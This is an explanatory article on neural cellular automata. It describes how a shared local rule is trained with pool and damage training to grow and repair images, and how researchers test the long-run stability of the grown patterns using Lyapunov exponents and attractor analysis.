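# Neural cellular automata as testbeds for self-repairing collective behavior

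## What is a neural cellular automaton?

A neural cellular automaton (NCA) is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states using the same small trained neural network. Each cell uses only its own state and the states of the cells next to it, and no central program directs the cells. Even so, an NCA can grow from a single cell into a picture of a lizard, and some NCAs rebuild the picture after a user erases part of it. Researchers have trained other NCAs to identify the handwritten digit that the cells form, to process medical images and to control simulated bodies.

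The current form of the NCA dates from 2020. In *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lemke, Ihm and colleagues searched three databases up to August 31, 2026 and found 396 relevant papers, many on medical imaging. Other researchers are more interested in how the cells behave as a group. They can train a group of identical cells to build something together, damage the result, and inspect every number involved.

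### The ordinary cellular automaton

Cellular automata date back to the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. An ordinary cellular automaton is a regular grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all follow the same rule. At each tick of a shared clock, every cell takes a new state that depends only on its own state and those of its neighbors. The best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, which became famous in 1970. Each cell is either alive or dead, and its neighborhood is the 3 × 3 block around it. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next tick. This rule can produce small shapes that crawl across the grid, even though it only specifies how individual cells change.

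Finding a rule that produces a chosen pattern is much harder than running a rule to see what pattern it produces. A 3 × 3 block of two-state cells has 2^9 = 512 possible arrangements, and a rule must specify the center cell's next state for each one. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, therefore count 2^512 possible rules, a number with 155 digits. For decades, people mostly wrote rules by hand and observed the results, though some used evolutionary algorithms to find rules that could reproduce simple patterns.

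### Replacing the rule with a network

In an NCA, a cell's state is a list of real numbers instead of "alive" or "dead", and a neural network replaces the rule. The network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that make the grid do what the designer wants. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows how to construct a network that reproduces any given cellular automaton with a finite number of states. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* describes simulations in which a network needed only 25 parameters to reproduce the Game of Life.

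Cells hold real numbers so that the rule can be trained using gradients. The designer runs the grid for some number of steps and computes the loss, a single number for how far the result is from the target. For a picture, this is usually the average squared difference between the cells' visible channels and the target's pixels. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is how quickly the loss would rise or fall with a tiny change in each parameter. Training adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, runs the grid again, and repeats this thousands of times. Because the same rule acts at every step of a run, computing the gradient requires tracing each parameter's effect back through all the steps. This works only where small changes in a parameter cause small changes in the outcome, so the cells need continuous values rather than a switch between dead and alive.

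Today the term "neural cellular automaton" usually refers to the design published in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020), but the idea of using a neural network as the automaton's rule is older. *Developmental Graph Cellular Automata* (Waldegrave, Stepney and Trefzer, 2023) traces the idea to Wulff and Hertz in 1992 and the name to Tavares and colleagues in 2015. The name may be older still, since Lemke and colleagues point to earlier algorithms with the same name, one of them from 1992, that often rested on very different ideas.

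The model grew out of a question about morphogenesis, the process by which an organism takes its shape. An animal starts as one cell, whose descendants form the same organs in the same places nearly every time. If an early mammalian embryo splits in two, each half becomes a complete individual, and a salamander can regrow a lost limb. Genetics explains much about what each cell contains, but biologists do not yet know how a group of cells determines what to build and when to stop. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, took this question to Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google researcher then known for DeepDream, a program that exaggerates the patterns an image-recognition network detects. In an email, Levin proposed that neural networks could help to explain regeneration and to design self-organizing systems, and he became a co-author of the 2020 article. The article compares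 the shared network to the genome and the cells' states to the chemical signals that make one cell differ from another. The analogy has limits. Ken Stanley, an AI researcher, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that natural evolution does not work toward a target shape, whereas the training of an NCA does.

### One step of the 2020 model

Each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels. The first three are the red, green and blue values of its visible pixel. The fourth, alpha, indicates whether the cell belongs to the living pattern. The other 12 are hidden channels with no preassigned meaning, and training determines how the cells use them. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest thinking of them as chemical concentrations or electric potentials. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that the method fails without them. A run starts from a seed, a single cell in the middle of the grid with its three color channels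 at 0 and its other 13 channels at 1. Every other cell starts with all 16 channels at 0.

A step begins with perception. The cell receives its own 16 numbers and, for each channel, estimates of how the value changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the 3 × 3 block. Both estimates come from Sobel filters, a standard image-processing tool. The horizontal filter adds up the right-hand column of the block with weights 1, 2 and 1 and subtracts the left-hand column with the same weights. The vertical filter subtracts the top row from the bottom row in the same way. Two filters on 16 channels give 32 numbers, so the cell perceives 48 in all. Mordvintsev and colleagues fixed the filters rather than letting the network learn them because living cells often rely on chemical gradients.

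With such filters, each of the seed's eight neighbors gets a different input at the first step. The cell to the right of the seed gets a horizontal reading of −2 and a vertical reading of 0 in each of the 13 channels where the seed's value is 1. The cell to the left gets +2 and 0, the cell above gets 0 and +2, and the diagonal cells get different combinations of +1 and −1. The pattern can therefore develop differently in each direction from the start, even though all eight cells apply the same rule.

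The filters also discard information, reducing the 128 numbers held by a cell's eight neighbors to 32 differences. If all eight neighbors have the same value in a channel, both filters output zero for that channel, whatever the value is. In *Growing Steerable Neural Cellular Automata*, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and Fouts (2023) later added a third filter, which compares a cell with the average of its neighbors. They report that it greatly improved training speed and performance.

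The 48 numbers then go into the network. Its first layer computes 128 weighted sums of them, adds an offset to each, and replaces every negative result with zero (the "relu" in the formula below). Its second layer computes 16 weighted sums of those 128 results and adds an offset to each. The first layer therefore has 48 × 128 = 6,144 weights and 128 offsets, and the second has 128 × 16 = 2,048 weights and 16 offsets. The total is 8,336 parameters, which the 2020 article rounds to about 8,000. Mordvintsev and colleagues estimate that in a physical version, each cell's tiny computer would need about 10 kilobytes for the program and 256 bytes for the state and intermediate results.

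The 16 outputs are changes, which the cell adds to its present state. The weights of the second layer start at zero, so an untrained rule leaves the grid as it is. Half of the updates never happen, because at every step each cell skips its update with probability one half, independently of the others. An ordinary cellular automaton updates in lockstep, which presupposes a clock common to all cells, and Mordvintsev and colleagues did not want a self-organizing system to depend on one. For a living cell, the whole update is

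s(t+1) = s(t) + m · (W₂ · relu(W₁ · p(t) + b₁) + b₂)

where s is the cell's 16 channels, p the 48 numbers it perceives, W₁ and W₂ the weights of the two layers, b₁ and b₂ their offsets, and m either 1 or 0 with equal chance.

The last operation is the alive mask. A cell counts as living if any cell in its 3 × 3 block, including itself, has an alpha above 0.1. The program resets all 16 channels of every other cell to zero, so empty space cannot store or pass on signals. Living cells whose own alpha is still below 0.1 form the growing edge of the pattern, which moves outward as their alpha crosses the threshold. Spitznagel and Keuper's reference software applies the test before and after the update and keeps only the cells that pass both times.

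This design has changed little. *NCPU* (2026), a study of NCAs that carry out binary arithmetic, still uses 16 channels, Sobel filters, a layer of 128 units and an update probability of one half.

### How fast information can travel

A cell perceives only a 3 × 3 block, so the effects of a change can spread by at most one cell per step. *Frequency-Time Diffusion with Neural Cellular Automata* (2024) notes that a signal needs about 100 steps to cross an image 100 cells wide. The lizard in the 2020 model is 40 × 40 cells, so a change at its left edge needs at least 39 steps to affect the right edge, and a reaction needs at least another 39 to get back. A signal from the seed in the middle needs at least about 20 steps to reach the edge.

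Random skipping slows the signal. A cell does not take up the signal on a step it skips, and it waits two steps on average for an update, so a signal passing along a single file of cells would need about 78 steps to cross. In a broad pattern, the signal can go around idle cells and typically takes between 39 and 78 steps. A large hole in the pattern lengthens the route until the hole closes, since signals have to go around it.

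These delays are long compared with the time the lizard takes to grow. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) retrained the model without random skipping, to make it easier to analyze, and found that the grid had reached the target picture by step 60. In that time, a signal can travel between center and rim three times, or from edge to edge one and a half times. This leaves little time for a signal to go from the rim to the center and back before the rim cells start to grow. Cells have to act on nearby information, because information from farther away is already many steps old when it arrives.

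### Reaching the picture and staying there

A low loss at the end of a training run means the grid shows the target at about the right moment. The cells keep updating after that, because the rule has no final step. When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran their first rules for longer than the training runs, some patterns died out, some never stopped growing and some were almost stable.

Mordvintsev and colleagues wanted the finished lizard to be an attractor, which is a state, or a repeating set of states, to which a system returns from nearby states. A marble at the bottom of a bowl, for example, rolls back after a small push. The attractor's basin of attraction, which corresponds to the bowl, is the set of all states from which the system ends in the attractor. If the finished lizard is an attractor with a wide basin, holding the picture and repairing it are the same ability, since erasing a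 leg only moves the grid to another state inside the basin. They tried to achieve this with pool training, which starts runs from the end states of earlier ones, and damage training, which also erases parts of some of those states first.

A grid's state includes more than the visible picture. A 40 × 40 grid with 16 channels holds 25,600 numbers, but the loss compares only the 6,400 in the color and alpha channels with the target. Kvalsund and Stovold observe that this leaves the hidden channels free to vary, so two grids can look the same and be in different states.

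### What a cell has no access to

Training uses the target picture, a lizard, only to compute the loss. After training, no cell stores a copy of the picture. Any information the cells retain about it is in the 8,336 parameters, which all cells share, and in the cells' current states.

A cell in the 2020 model receives no coordinates either, though Lemke and colleagues report that some later designs add each cell's position to what it perceives. The cell can distinguish directions, because the designer fixes which way the filters point. When Mordvintsev and colleagues rotated the filters, the same rule grew a rotated pattern without retraining. But direction alone does not tell a cell whether it lies in the head or the tail. The cell also has no step counter, and a cell twenty places away can influence it only through the cells in between, which takes at least twenty steps.

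Two cells that perceive the same 48 numbers compute the same change, even if one belongs in the head and the other in the tail. The head and tail can form differently only if the cells build up differences in their channels as the pattern grows. After damage, the remaining cells must still hold enough of those differences to rebuild the missing part.

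## How is one local rule trained to grow, hold and repair a pattern?

All the cells share one set of parameters, so training has to find a single rule that produces a head in one place and a tail in another. The usual method is backpropagation through time, a standard way to train networks that apply the same parameters repeatedly. Lemke and colleagues found a few NCAs trained with genetic algorithms instead, but describe these as exceptions.

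### Sending the error back through every step

Once the program has run the grid from the seed for T steps and computed the loss, it works backward from the last step to the first, computing how much the loss would change if any number in the grid had been slightly different. Write s(t) for the state of the whole grid after t steps, θ for the rule's parameters, F for one step (with that run's random skips held fixed) and L for the loss. Then

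s(t+1) = F(s(t), θ)

e(t) = ∂L/∂s(t) = e(t+1) · ∂s(t+1)/∂s(t)

∂L/∂θ = the sum, over t from 0 to T − 1, of e(t+1) · ∂F(s(t), θ)/∂θ

Here e(t) is the error signal, with one value for every channel of every cell. At the last step it is zero in the hidden channels, because the loss ignores them. One step earlier the hidden channels have an error signal too, because the network used their values to compute the final colors. Training can thus give a purpose to channels the designer left undefined. The error signal also spreads one cell per backward step, so a wrong pixel in the tail can affect how the rule acts on cells twenty places away, twenty steps earlier.

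The last formula adds the contributions of all cell updates in a run into one gradient. Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, counted about 500 living cells in a finished lizard. If half of them update at each of 80 steps, a run involves up to 20,000 cell updates. If cells in the head and the tail receive the same inputs but need different colors, their contributions pull the parameters in opposite directions, so training favors rules that make the two places differ earlier in the run.

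Long runs can make the gradient unreliable, because each backward step multiplies the error signal. If every step enlarged it by 10%, it would grow more than 9,000-fold over 96 steps. Designers therefore limit the size of the gradient before using it. *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025), which uses a version of the 2020 procedure, divides the gradient by its length, while *Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025), a study of NCAs that grow digits, caps the length at 1.

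### Why memory limits the length of a run

Running an NCA requires storing only the current state of the grid, but training it also requires storing the intermediate results of every step until the backward pass has used them. Training memory therefore grows with the number of cells times the number of steps, even when the rule has few parameters.

Spitznagel and Keuper measured how much memory training takes. On a 64 × 64 grid, training an NCA with 19,376 parameters for 32 steps used 2,813 megabytes at its peak. A U-Net, a common image-processing network that makes a single pass, used 196 megabytes despite having 2.8 million parameters. On a 256 × 256 grid with 128 steps, the NCA needed 14.3 gigabytes to train on one picture but only 0.4 gigabytes to run. Doubling the side of the grid quadruples the number of cells and doubles the number of steps a signal needs to reach the edge, so training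 takes roughly eight times as much memory. A 512 × 512 picture did not fit on their 24-gigabyte graphics card.

This problem shaped the early research. *studying growth* (2022), which reports on a reimplementation of the 2020 model, gives a limit of about 7,500 cells and 100 updates on the graphics cards available through Google's Colab service. One remedy is gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. In *Attention-based Neural Cellular Automata* (2022), it roughly halved memory use but slowed the backward pass. More recently, Spitznagel and Keuper used a separate network to compress a 256 × 256 picture to a 32 × 32 grid and ran the NCA on that. With 16 steps instead of 128, training took 474 megabytes, about a thirtieth as much. The cells in this design no longer correspond to single pixels, and the compressing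 network has to be trained first.

### Growth alone

The first training recipe of 2020 starts every run from the seed and applies the loss once, at the end. According to Masumori and colleagues, a run usually lasts a random number of steps between 64 and 96. Because it may stop at any step in that range, the picture has to be right throughout.

The loss measures the grid only between steps 64 and 96, so it doesn't constrain what a rule does afterward. One rule might build a lizard and then stop changing it, while another might form a lizard briefly and keep growing until it fills the grid. If both grids look right between those steps, both rules get the same loss. This explains why the first rules trained by Mordvintsev and colleagues behaved so differently from one another in longer runs.

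In *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison under controlled conditions. All ten of their growth-only models reproduced the target accurately at step 96, but eight had lost it by step 4,096. Some researchers still train from the seed alone. *Conditional Morphogenesis* starts every round from fresh seeds and runs for 64 steps, to force the rule to learn the whole course of growth. That may be enough if the user stops the run when the digit appears.

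Mordvintsev and colleagues considered fixing this by training on much longer runs and applying the loss many times during each run, but they chose a method that needed less memory and time.

### Pool training

The second recipe keeps a pool of 1,024 states, all of them seeds at first. Each round draws a small batch from the pool, runs the rule on it, and puts the results back. In the version below, the line marked with an asterisk is used only in damage training.

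```
pool = 1,024 copies of the seed
repeat for about 8,000 rounds:
    batch = 8 states drawn at random from the pool
    sort the batch from highest loss to lowest
    replace the first state (the worst) with the seed
  * erase a random circle from each of the last three (the best)
    n = a random whole number from 64 to 96
    run the rule for n steps on all 8 states
    loss = average squared error of the visible channels
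    send the error back through the n steps; adjust the rule
    return the 8 end states to their places in the pool
```

Suppose place 300 in the pool holds a seed. The program samples the seed and applies the half-trained rule to it for 80 steps, producing a green blob with no tail. It then puts the blob back in place 300.

The program draws 8 of the 1,024 places each round, so it returns to place 300 after about 128 rounds on average. This time the run starts from the blob and lasts 70 steps. The pattern is 150 steps old by the end, but the error travels back through only the last 70, because the program treats the stored blob as a fixed starting point. Adding the missing tail and leaving the correct parts alone lowers the loss. The program then puts the nearly complete lizard back into the pool.

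By the third draw, the lizard is among the best three of its batch. In pool training, the run starts from the lizard as it is, and the rule does best by keeping the visible picture unchanged. In damage training, the program first erases a circle from the lizard. If this removes a foreleg, the rule has to rebuild it before the run ends. If the lizard had been the worst of the eight, the program would have replaced it with a seed, and growth in place 300 would have started again.

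This allows training on old patterns with only the memory needed for a short run. If each of the eight states were equally likely to be the worst, a pattern would go through eight runs on average, or about 640 steps, before a seed replaced it. Good patterns last longer because the program discards the state with the highest loss.

Without a seed in every batch, the pool would soon contain only grown patterns, and the rule could lose its ability to start from a single cell. Mordvintsev and colleagues used the seed to replace the worst state rather than a random one because this clears out failed patterns and makes early training more stable. Early in training the pool is still full of incomplete and misshapen lizards, so the rule also learns to correct its own typical mistakes.

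If something the rule does at step 50 causes a problem at step 300, pool training cannot carry the error back to step 50, because it treats the stored states it starts from as fixed. It can still teach the rule to correct the problem once it appears in a stored state.

Other training methods also build long runs from short ones. *Image segmentation via Cellular Automata* (2020) runs the cells for a few steps at a time, then randomly keeps or resets both the input image and the cells' states. Pool training is still used. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained NCAs on mazes and Sudoku with a pool of earlier states, to which they added random noise, damage and changes of target. When they removed parts of this procedure, the rules did worse on puzzles harder than those in training.

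Randomly skipping updates also affects training. Zuo and colleagues used pool training on twenty models. All ten models that skipped half their updates passed the accuracy test, but only three of the ten that updated every cell at every step did. Six of the seven failures ended with an empty grid, which cannot regrow because the alive mask keeps resetting every cell to zero. Skipping is not essential, however. When they retrained two of the failed configurations with smaller parameter changes per round, all four attempts succeeded. The ten models trained with skipping also worked when every cell updated at every step.

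### Damage training

Mordvintsev and colleagues tested whether models from pool training could already repair damage. They let the patterns grow for 100 steps, then removed half of the picture or cut a square from its center. The lizard pattern recovered quite well, although its training had not required this. The researchers warn that other models may leave the damage unrepaired, grow without control or destroy themselves. In pool training, the rule is trained to correct errors it produces itself, which do not usually include the loss of half the pattern.

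The third recipe adds this practice by erasing circles from the three best of the eight sampled states. All 16 channels are set to zero inside each circle, which erases the hidden channels as well as the colors. The surrounding cells have to supply the information the rule needs to rebuild the missing part. Because the program damages the best states, the runs start from patterns with few other faults. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that the resulting models were much more robust, even to some rectangular cuts that were not used in training.

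*Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) grew machines out of blocks. With damage training, a caterpillar-like machine cut in half regrew 99% of its blocks, compared with 30% without it. The 2026 experiment by Zuo and colleagues is more informative because it compares all three recipes using the same network, the same two target pictures (a flower and a heart) and five models per picture. They erased a circle at step 96 and measured how much of the resulting error was gone 80 steps later. A score of 100% means full recovery, and a negative score means the picture became worse than it was just after the damage.

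| Recipe | Starting states | What lowers the loss | Recovery, flower | Recovery, heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth alone | Seeds | Reaching the picture on time | −46% | −46% |
| Pool training | Seeds and earlier end states | Also completing the picture and keeping it | −7% | +4% |
| Damage training | The same, some with erased circles | Also rebuilding missing parts | +85% | +99% |

Pool training barely improved repair here, unlike with the 2020 lizard. This suggests that repair without damage training depends on the picture and luck, though two pictures are too few to show how much. The samples are also small. For the heart, Zuo and colleagues report that the confidence interval for the difference between growth-only and damage-trained models includes zero. They also damaged half of each batch, slightly more than the three in eight in the original recipe.

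### Where the target is during training

Only the training program compares the pattern with the target lizard, and it does so for the whole grid at once. The words "hold" and "repair" can suggest that the cells make this comparison themselves and correct the difference, but they don't. Etcheverry and colleagues list the need for global training as a limitation of their own system, which runs without central control but requires a global loss and a way to send errors across the whole grid during training.

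The trained rule regrows a lizard's leg because parameters that did so gave a lower loss during training. If the designer changed the target to a heart, the cells would keep building lizards until someone retrained the rule. Training also did not optimize the rule's response to damage that leaves the cells in a state unlike any that occurred in training.

### Changing what a cell perceives

Spitznagel and Keuper's software offers several kinds of perception, including the 2020 model's fixed Sobel filters. They compared six kinds by training each rule to grow five different emojis, with an extra input to every cell that specifies which emoji to build. They also changed the pool of stored states. Each training round starts from a stored state with a set probability and otherwise from a fresh seed, and the oldest states leave the pool first, whatever their loss. The program damages some stored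 states and gives others a new target emoji, so that the rule learns to turn one picture into another.

The table gives their results for damage. The distance is LPIPS, which uses a trained image-recognition network to estimate how different two pictures look. Lower values are better.

| Perception | Parameters | Distance before damage (step 149) | Distance after recovery (step 449) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
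| Fixed Sobel filters, 3 × 3 | 8,000 | 0.124 | 0.144 | 84.92% |
| Learned filters, 3 × 3 | 23,000 | 0.060 | 0.128 | 58.74% |
| Learned filters with adjustable sampling positions | 27,000 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 96.17% |
| Learned filters, 5 × 5 | 51,000 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 89.58% |
| Learned 3 × 3 filters plus spaced-out 5 × 5 filters | 71,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 98.32% |
| Attention, 3 × 3 | 80,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 85.78% |

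Spitznagel and Keuper's results only partly support their conclusion that richer perception consistently improves regeneration. The fixed Sobel filters score higher on recovery than the learned 3 × 3 filters, and attention, in which the network computes how much weight to give each neighbor, scores lower than three smaller designs.

The recovery score explains some of this, because it measures the return to each model's own earlier quality, and the Sobel model had less quality to regain. Despite their much lower score, the learned 3 × 3 filters gave a slightly better picture after recovery (0.128 against 0.144). The number of parameters also varies tenfold across the table, which makes it hard to separate the effect of perception from that of size. But size is not the whole explanation, since the 27,000-parameter model recovered better than the one with 80,000.

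The two designs with the best recovery can both read cells outside the 3 × 3 block. In the combined design, the 5 × 5 filter samples every second cell and so covers a 9 × 9 area. A signal can then travel four cells per step instead of one, which shortens the delay between damage and a coordinated response. However, the rule is less local, because a cell now reads the states of cells it does not touch.

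Spitznagel and Keuper also trained the learned 3 × 3 filters without a pool. Recovery from damage fell from 58.74% to −196.18%, meaning the pictures kept getting worse after the damage. In their published algorithm, the damage step is part of the pool procedure, so removing the pool seems to remove the training on repair too. The result therefore shows the combined benefit of the pool and the damage training, whereas the comparison by Zuo and colleagues separates them.

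## Do the grown patterns stay stable over long runs?

A lizard pattern that looks finished may still be changing, because the image shows only four of each cell's 16 channels. "Stable" can mean that the image stays the same, that the whole state of the grid settles, or that the grid returns to its earlier behavior after a disturbance. A trained NCA can have any of these properties without the others, and researchers test for each one differently.

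### The picture after thousands of steps

The picture is the easiest thing to check. Zuo and colleagues measured its squared error at step 96, the length of the longest training run, and again at step 4,096. They counted a picture as lost if its error was above 0.15. The table gives the median error of five models for each recipe and target.

| Recipe | Flower, step 96 | Flower, step 4,096 | Heart, step 96 | Heart, step 4,096 |
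|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth alone | 0.000066 | 0.26 | 0.000019 | 0.34 |
| Pool training | 0.00011 | 0.00065 | 0.000061 | 0.000085 |
| Damage training | 0.00043 | 0.00070 | 0.00057 | 0.0013 |

The growth-only models were the most accurate at step 96 but by far the least accurate at step 4,096, so accuracy at the end of training is a poor guide to later behavior. All twenty models from the other two recipes kept their picture, though they drifted a little. The median error of the pool-trained flowers rose about sixfold but stayed at less than 1/200 of the limit.

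These errors cover only the visible channels. In *TextNCA* (2026), a study of an NCA that processes text, the hidden state was still changing at the last step used in training. Further steps could carry it out of the range that the output layer had learned to decode. Similarly, in some digit classifiers, internal signals keep growing after the labels have settled.

### What a grid can settle into

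If every cell updates at every step, the grid's current state determines its next one. Such a grid can settle into several kinds of attractor. At a fixed point, the next state equals the current one, so the grid stops changing. On a limit cycle, the grid repeats the same series of states. Quasi-periodic motion combines rhythms whose periods never line up exactly, so the grid keeps coming close to earlier states without repeating them. Chaotic motion doesn't repeat either, and two runs that start from almost the same state soon diverge. The picture could look still in any of these cases, provided any motion is small or stays in the hidden channels.

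The largest Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast two nearly identical states move apart or together. If the gap between them starts at g(0), then after t steps it is roughly

g(t) ≈ g(0) · e^(λt)

To estimate λ, a researcher runs two copies of the grid that differ very slightly, measures the gap after one step, scales it back to its original size, and repeats. If r(t) is the factor by which the gap changed at step t, then over N steps

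λ ≈ (1/N) · [ln r(1) + ln r(2) + … + ln r(N)]

Suppose each step shrinks a gap of 0.0001 to 0.000099. Each r is then 0.99, so λ is ln 0.99, or about −0.01. Without the rescaling, the gap would shrink to about 1/23,000 of its size in 1,000 steps. With λ = +0.01, it would grow about 22,000-fold. A grid has as many exponents as it has numbers in its state, one for each independent direction in which two states can differ. The largest matters most for stability because the fastest-growing part of a gap soon outweighs the rest. If the largest exponent is negative, small disturbances die out, while a positive one is a sign of chaos.

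In *Self-Replication, Spontaneous Mutations, and Exponential Genetic Drift in Neural Cellular Automata*, Sinapayen (2023) considered chaos as a reason why each division of a self-replicating pattern might differ from the last, even when all cells updated together. Sinapayen cited as evidence that runs from the same starting point seemed to end in similar results. That is evidence that the model is deterministic, but not that it is chaotic. A test for chaos has to start from two slightly different states and measure whether the difference between them grows.

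### Three geckos that keep moving

Kvalsund and Stovold made this measurement on the 2020 model's lizard, which they call a gecko. They used the original code with pool training and damage, but updated every cell at every step. They trained three versions that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. All three maintained the picture and repaired damage to it.

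The gecko looked finished at step 60, but its full state of 25,600 numbers took much longer to settle. In the run that Kvalsund and Stovold plotted, the state was still approaching its final motion between steps 400 and 1,000. To calculate the exponents, they ran each grid for 4,000 steps before measuring it for another 10,000. They also used Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into regular rhythms, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the state varies most.

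| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest exponent | 0.0 | −0.005 | −0.009 |
| Second-largest exponent | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Tenth-largest exponent | −0.013 | −0.012 | −0.016 |
| Independent rhythms | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Directions that account for 95% of the variation | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| Kvalsund and Stovold's reading | Periodic | Quasi-periodic | Quasi-periodic |

None of the three versions has a positive Lyapunov exponent, so there is no sign of chaos, but none comes to rest either. Version 1 follows a simple loop, while the other two follow more complicated paths. Version 2 had 23 clear peaks in its spectrum and version 3 had 84, including those at multiples or combinations of other frequencies, which the count of rhythms leaves out.

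The motion is too small for a viewer to see. Version 1's loop fits into a rectangle of about 0.016 by 0.017, so no single number in the grid can vary by more than about 0.023. All three geckos work while oscillating, although earlier researchers had mostly treated oscillation in an NCA as a sign of failure and assumed that a working one came to rest. In version 3, the oscillation had appeared by round 2,000 of 8,000 in training.

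Three networks are a small sample, and Kvalsund and Stovold don't claim that all NCAs oscillate. But these three had the same design and target, and changing only the random seed produced three quite different kinds of motion underlying the same picture.

### Can a grid oscillate if all its exponents are negative?

The exponents of versions 2 and 3 don't seem to fit the oscillations. In the classification that Kvalsund and Stovold use, a limit cycle has one exponent of zero, quasi-periodic motion has several, and a fixed point has only negative exponents. Both kinds of oscillation have at least one exponent of zero because, if one copy of the grid runs slightly ahead of another on the same path, the gap between them neither grows nor shrinks in the long run.

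Kvalsund and Stovold considered two explanations. Some exponents might really be zero, with the estimates slightly off, or the oscillations might be dying out very slowly. To test these, they ran both versions for 60,000 steps and measured the size of the motion every 2,000 steps by summing the distances between the states and their center. The sum stayed around 726 for version 2 (standard deviation 0.4) and around 344 for version 3 (standard deviation 0.8). Neither showed a downward trend, so they concluded that numerical error had likely thrown off the estimates.

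The long run is strong evidence against a fixed point. If version 2 were approaching one at a rate of −0.005, its oscillation would halve about every 140 steps and shrink more than 20,000-fold between measurements. At the rates Kvalsund and Stovold estimated, any attractor approaching a fixed point should have reached it long before step 60,000, though they allow that some of these attractors could in theory reach one later.

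Their appeal to numerical error is less convincing. It is plausible for version 2, since their method also gave 0.003 for an exponent known to be zero in a standard test system. But version 3's largest exponent is −0.009, and they report values of 0.00006 and −0.00006 for the same model at earlier stages of training, so the method can evidently return values very close to zero when the true exponent is near zero.

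Version 3 could also be on a long cycle that repeats exactly after some whole number of steps, a possibility Kvalsund and Stovold don't discuss. The rule that a cycle has a zero exponent comes from systems in continuous time, but an NCA moves in whole steps, and a system of this kind can repeat forever with only negative exponents. For example, if a number x is replaced at every step with 3.2 · x · (1 − x), almost any start between 0 and 1 leads to alternation between about 0.513 and 0.799. The exponent is about −0.92, because two nearby starting values quickly fall into the same alternation. If version 3 is on such a cycle, its spectrum could look much like that of quasi-periodic motion, which requires zero exponents even in a step-by-step system. Checking whether the grid ever returns to exactly the same state would help distinguish the two.

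So the geckos oscillate, and small disturbances to them die out. Kvalsund and Stovold believe that versions 2 and 3 are quasi-periodic, but this is less certain.

### The same picture in a different state

A Lyapunov exponent measures whether very small disturbances grow or shrink. A system with a narrow basin of attraction can recover from all of these and still fail to return to its original state after a larger one. Kvalsund and Stovold therefore disturbed their gecko patterns directly and followed each one for 1,500 steps.

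When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 was added to the living cells of versions 1 and 3, five times each, every run returned to its original oscillation. After circles like those used in damage training were erased, the picture recovered every time, but in some runs the hidden state did not return to its original loop. Version 1 settled into a second loop whose center was 0.6 away from that of the first, about 35 times the width of the loop itself. In runs that returned to the original loop, the center shifted by only 0.0009. Version 3 also had a second mode, which was 1.7 away from the first and had a simpler shape. The runs that ended there were within 0.004 of one another, which suggests that they had settled and were not still recovering.

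Kvalsund and Stovold leave open whether these second modes are separate attractors. They suggest that different injuries may lead to different ones. Training allows this because the loss ignores the hidden channels. The difference may not matter to a designer who cares only about the picture, but it does matter if the hidden channels hold a record that the cells need later.

In *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) studied a gecko-shaped pattern that switches between green and blue whenever it receives a signal. They compressed each state of the whole grid to a point on a flat map and tracked how the point moved. After 1,000 or 2,000 rounds of training, the path led from the seed to green and then to blue. From about 4,000 rounds on, it formed a loop between the two colors.

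A flat map can make different states look the same, just as a spiral staircase looks like a circle from above, so the "green" states on the map might not have been a single state. Stovold and colleagues therefore looked for loops in the original data with persistent homology, a method that connects points within a growing distance of each other and records which holes last. They found one large loop, which confirms that the gecko returns to the same green state.

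They then set the middle of a blue gecko to zero at step 600. The gecko regrew its shape but lost the information about its color, coming back green and staying green for the rest of the run. When they kept sending the signal every 150 steps, the next signal arrived before the gecko had fully recovered, and the state spiraled between the two attractors. This demonstration used one trained model, but it clearly shows repair leading to the wrong attractor.

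Other claims about attractors rest only on plots. *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels* (2026) describes an NCA's hidden state as settling into its attractor basin, based on a two-dimensional plot of the state's path for a single digit. Such a plot can show that the motion slows down or stays in one region. Establishing a basin also requires starting from nearby states and checking that they end up in the same place.

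### What random updating changes

Kvalsund and Stovold's results come from grids without the standard model's random skipping. With skipping, one state can have many possible successors, so an oscillating grid can't keep repeating the same cycle exactly. Mathematicians define attractors differently for such systems, and the tools used on the three geckos may need changes to work on them. No one has tested whether the standard lizard oscillates in the same way or has second modes.

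Zuo and colleagues come closest to an answer. They added noise of size 0.001 to the living cells at step 96, then ran the disturbed and undisturbed grids for 64 steps with the same random skips in cell updates. In pool-trained models, the difference between the two grids shrank, at average exponential rates of −0.024 per step for the flower and −0.033 for the heart, to about a fifth and an eighth of its original size. In growth-only models it grew, at rates of +0.017 and +0.023, to about three and four times its original size. The damage-trained models were in between, at −0.008 and +0.002, and both uncertainty ranges included zero.

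Zuo and colleagues point out that a rate measured over 64 steps is not a Lyapunov exponent. It also doesn't reliably predict whether the picture will last, since five models in which the gap grew still kept their picture to step 4,096. Training on damage made the models much better at repair but no better at shrinking small disturbances, so these seem to be separate abilities.

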